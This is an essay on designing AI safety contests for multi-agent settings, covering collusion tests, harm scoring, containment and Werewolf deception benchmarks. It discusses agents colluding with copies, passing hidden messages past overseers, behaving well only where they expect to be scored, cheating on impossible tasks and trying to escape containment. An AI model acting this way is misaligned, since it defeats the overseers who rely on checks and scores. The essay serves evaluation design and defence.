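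A safety contest needs some scenarios where agents should not cooperate. In a useful scenario, one agent would check another's work, since many proposals for making AI safe rely on such checks. Suppose the checker reports 90% of the faults in a stranger's work but only 60% of those in work by a copy of itself. It may be protecting the copy, or the two may share blind spots. Organisers could show it the copy's work again under a stranger's name. If it still reports only 60% of the faults, shared blind spots are the more likely explanation, although it might have recognised the copy's style.

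Reading the agents' messages may not be enough to detect collusion. Hammond and colleagues cite an experiment in which GPT-4, now an old model, succeeded 26% of the time in passing a hidden message to another model without an equally capable overseer noticing. Organisers could have a separate program reword every message while keeping its meaning, and check whether the agents then coordinate less well. Worse coordination would suggest that the exact wording carried information, but it could also mean that the rewording had distorted legitimate messages.

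Agents may also collude without sending messages. Two copies of one program can choose the same high price because they reason the same way. Limiting each team to one entry, as organisers might after the 2004 prisoner's dilemma contest, wouldn't prevent this if several teams used the same language model. A better check would be to run each entry with partners built on the same model, then with partners built on different models, and compare the harm to third parties.

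Research on these tests is at an early stage. In 2025, Hammond and colleagues found few studies of collusion among language-model agents. *Colosseum* (2026), unrelated to DARPA's radio test bed of the same name, is about auditing collusion in groups of agents meant to cooperate.

### Partners who exploit

Organisers need some exploitative background agents to tell tit for tat from a program that always cooperates, but these agents make harm harder to measure. In the ten-round prisoner's dilemma, a program that always defects scores 50 points against one that always cooperates and 14 against tit for tat. If the program that always cooperates is the reference, tit for tat counts as doing 36 points of harm to the defector by refusing to be exploited.

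Organisers could measure harm to exploitative agents against a lower reference score. This would be better than ignoring such harm, which would leave entries free to do anything to a partner they could provoke into defecting. Two programs that always defect score 10 points each against one another, so organisers could count harm to a defector only when its score falls below 10. Tit for tat would then not count as harming a defector, but an entry that drove the defector out of the game would.

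This is harder in games with more possible moves, where people may disagree about who is exploiting whom. An agent that threatens to walk away from a negotiation could be resisting an unfair demand or making one. Before seeing the entries, organisers would have to write down whether each background agent counts as exploitative.

### A minimum in every scenario

An average score can hide a bad result, as in Melting Pot. An entry might raise each background agent's return by 2 points in nine scenarios, lower it by 10 in the tenth, and still average a gain of 0.8. A safety contest could instead limit the harm an entry may do in any scenario.

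The cost is that harmless entries will sometimes fail through bad luck. Suppose each scenario has a 5% chance of wrongly failing a harmless entry, and the results are independent. With 51 scenarios, the number in Melting Pot's final, the chance of at least one false failure is

1 − 0.95⁵¹ ≈ 93%.

Organisers could reduce this to about 12% by repeating any failed scenario with new games and failing an entry only if it fails the scenario both times. But the repeat would also give harmful entries a second chance, so organisers should play more games in it.

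Rare harms are harder to measure. If an entry does nothing seriously harmful in 80 games of a scenario, its true rate of serious harm could still be as high as 3.7%, at 95% confidence. If a harm would matter even once in a thousand interactions, organisers would need about 3,000 games without it to rule out a higher rate with the same confidence. A contest can find some dangerous behaviour, but finding none doesn't show that an agent is safe.

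### Secrecy and containment

Entrants learn something about secret scenarios from every score, so the scenarios gradually stop being secret. Organisers can publish them after each contest and write new ones for the next. Patel and colleagues released both their scenarios and scoring records, which lets outsiders look for mistakes in the scoring. New scenarios make it hard to compare results from one year to the next, so organisers could keep a few secret and reuse them for several years.

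Earlier organisers only had to hide the tests from the people who wrote the entries. The METR case suggests that organisers may now have to hide them from the entries too, because an agent that works out how it is being scored could behave well only where it expects to be scored.

Containment means limiting what an entry can reach and having people ready to stop it. Organisers should also decide beforehand what happens if an entry tries to get out. If it only lost a few points, a high-scoring entry could still win. It would be safer to stop the run, disqualify the entry and report the attempt as one of the contest's findings.

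METR found that most of the agents that looked for ways to cheat had been given tasks that were impossible by mistake. Organisers should therefore check that every scenario has a solution. They could also include a few impossible tasks on purpose, with strict containment, and give credit to agents that report they can't do them.

Strict technical rules also keep people out. Patel and colleagues ran every entry in the same software container, which kept the hidden scenarios inside the test system. Of 300 submission attempts, 53 failed the platform's checks before producing a score. Only 24 of the 149 registered teams got a valid score in either track, and 11 got one in both. Many of the others may have lost interest for unrelated reasons, but a contest with tighter containment would probably lose more teams. It might also exclude entries that use a company's model over the internet, because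 those models run on machines the organisers don't control.

### Why capability and harm need separate scores

Organisers might want to combine an entry's results into one number by subtracting harm from the focal agents' total:

score = focal total − weight × harm.

Using a reference return of 6 for each background agent, X does 8 points of harm, Y does none and Z does 12. Their scores are

X: 40 − 8 × weight

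Y: 32

Z: 52 − 12 × weight.

Z wins if the weight is below about 1.67, and Y wins if it is above. The organisers' choice of weight therefore decides the winner, and entrants who know the weight can calculate how much harm is worth doing. Publishing the two numbers separately avoids this and lets readers distinguish an agent that cooperates well from one that is harmless because it can't do anything.

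Pant and Yu designed their benchmark to show how the ranking of learning methods changes with the reward rule. Organisers could likewise publish rankings under several scoring rules, although this would make it harder to announce a single result.

### Game Arena and Werewolf

Google DeepMind and the contest platform Kaggle run Game Arena, a competition with a stated safety purpose. Language models play games against one another, and the results are public. Kelly (2026) announced in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* that the competition would add Werewolf and poker alongside chess.

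In Werewolf, a few players are secretly werewolves, and the rest are villagers who try to identify them through discussion and voting. Kelly, a product manager at Google DeepMind, says the game tests whether a model can detect manipulation and how well it can deceive, both without real-world consequences. Kelly presents this as research towards agents that protect people from bad actors.

The January 2026 leaderboard ranked the models by a single "equilibrium rating" and also gave the average cost of a game. Google's own Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash took the top two places. The leaderboard did not score lying and detecting lies separately, so a model could have earned a high rating by being good at either. *WOLF*, a research benchmark based on the same game, measures the two separately, which is much more useful for safety than a ranking, and reports that language models deceive convincingly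 but are weak at detecting deception.

Werewolf also gives little evidence of whether a model is inclined to deceive, because the rules require werewolves to lie, and even an honest model will lie if it follows them. A test of inclination would need a game where lying is possible and advantageous but nobody has told the model to lie.

Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* says that the game environments and the software connecting models to them are open source, and that every model plays every other many times. The open code lets outsiders check a competition in which the host's own models take part. Publishing it is less risky here than in a contest with fixed scenarios, because much of the difficulty comes from the other players, but developers can still train their models on the games.

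### Could a safety contest make AI more dangerous?

Some of the skills that help agents cooperate, such as the ability to make credible commitments, also help them coerce others. Trivedi and colleagues give this example in connection with Melting Pot, citing the 2020 paper *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* by Dafoe and colleagues.

The ability to make binding promises can help players cooperate, but it can also help one player gain at the other's expense. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, a player's binding promise to cooperate if the other does makes cooperation worthwhile for both. If two players instead have to divide ten points and get nothing if they disagree, a player who makes a binding promise to reject anything below nine leaves the other with a choice between one point and none. Hammond and colleagues add that commitments can also protect an agent, for instance if it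 commits to never giving in to threats.

Persuasion has the same problem, because an agent that can convince others to join a fair agreement can probably convince some of them to accept an unfair one. A contest that offers prizes for these skills and publishes the winning methods may speed up the development of the capabilities it was meant to make safe.

The Melting Pot organisers aim for differential progress, which means advancing skills that help with cooperation more than they help with other things. This is a sensible aim, but the contest didn't measure whether it achieved it. The winning entry was good at recognising its own side and taking territory from everyone else, which is some evidence that the contest didn't achieve its aim.

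Organisers could test whether each winning method helps cooperation more than exploitation. They could compare it with a baseline in two sets of games, one where it can create gains for both sides and one where it can only take from a partner. If a method adds 2 points to each side's return in the first set but takes an extra 5 points from the partner in the second, it would be hard to call it differential progress. With language models, organisers could also tell the same agent to exploit its partners and measure how much the method helps. Publishing the results would reveal which methods are good for coercion, so organisers might have to withhold some details.

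The Melting Pot contest offered $10,000 in prizes and up to $50,000 in computing support, which is very little compared with what companies can earn from persuasive and capable agents. A contest of that size probably does little to speed up either dangerous or cooperative skills, so its organisers can't dismiss the risk as small while claiming a large benefit.

The case for a contest is stronger if it rewards skills that companies have less reason to develop themselves, such as detecting collusion, refusing to join it, and avoiding harm to third parties. Even these skills have some dual use, because colluders can use a good collusion detector to practise avoiding detection. Organisers can reduce that risk by keeping the best detectors private and limiting how many times entrants can submit agents to them.
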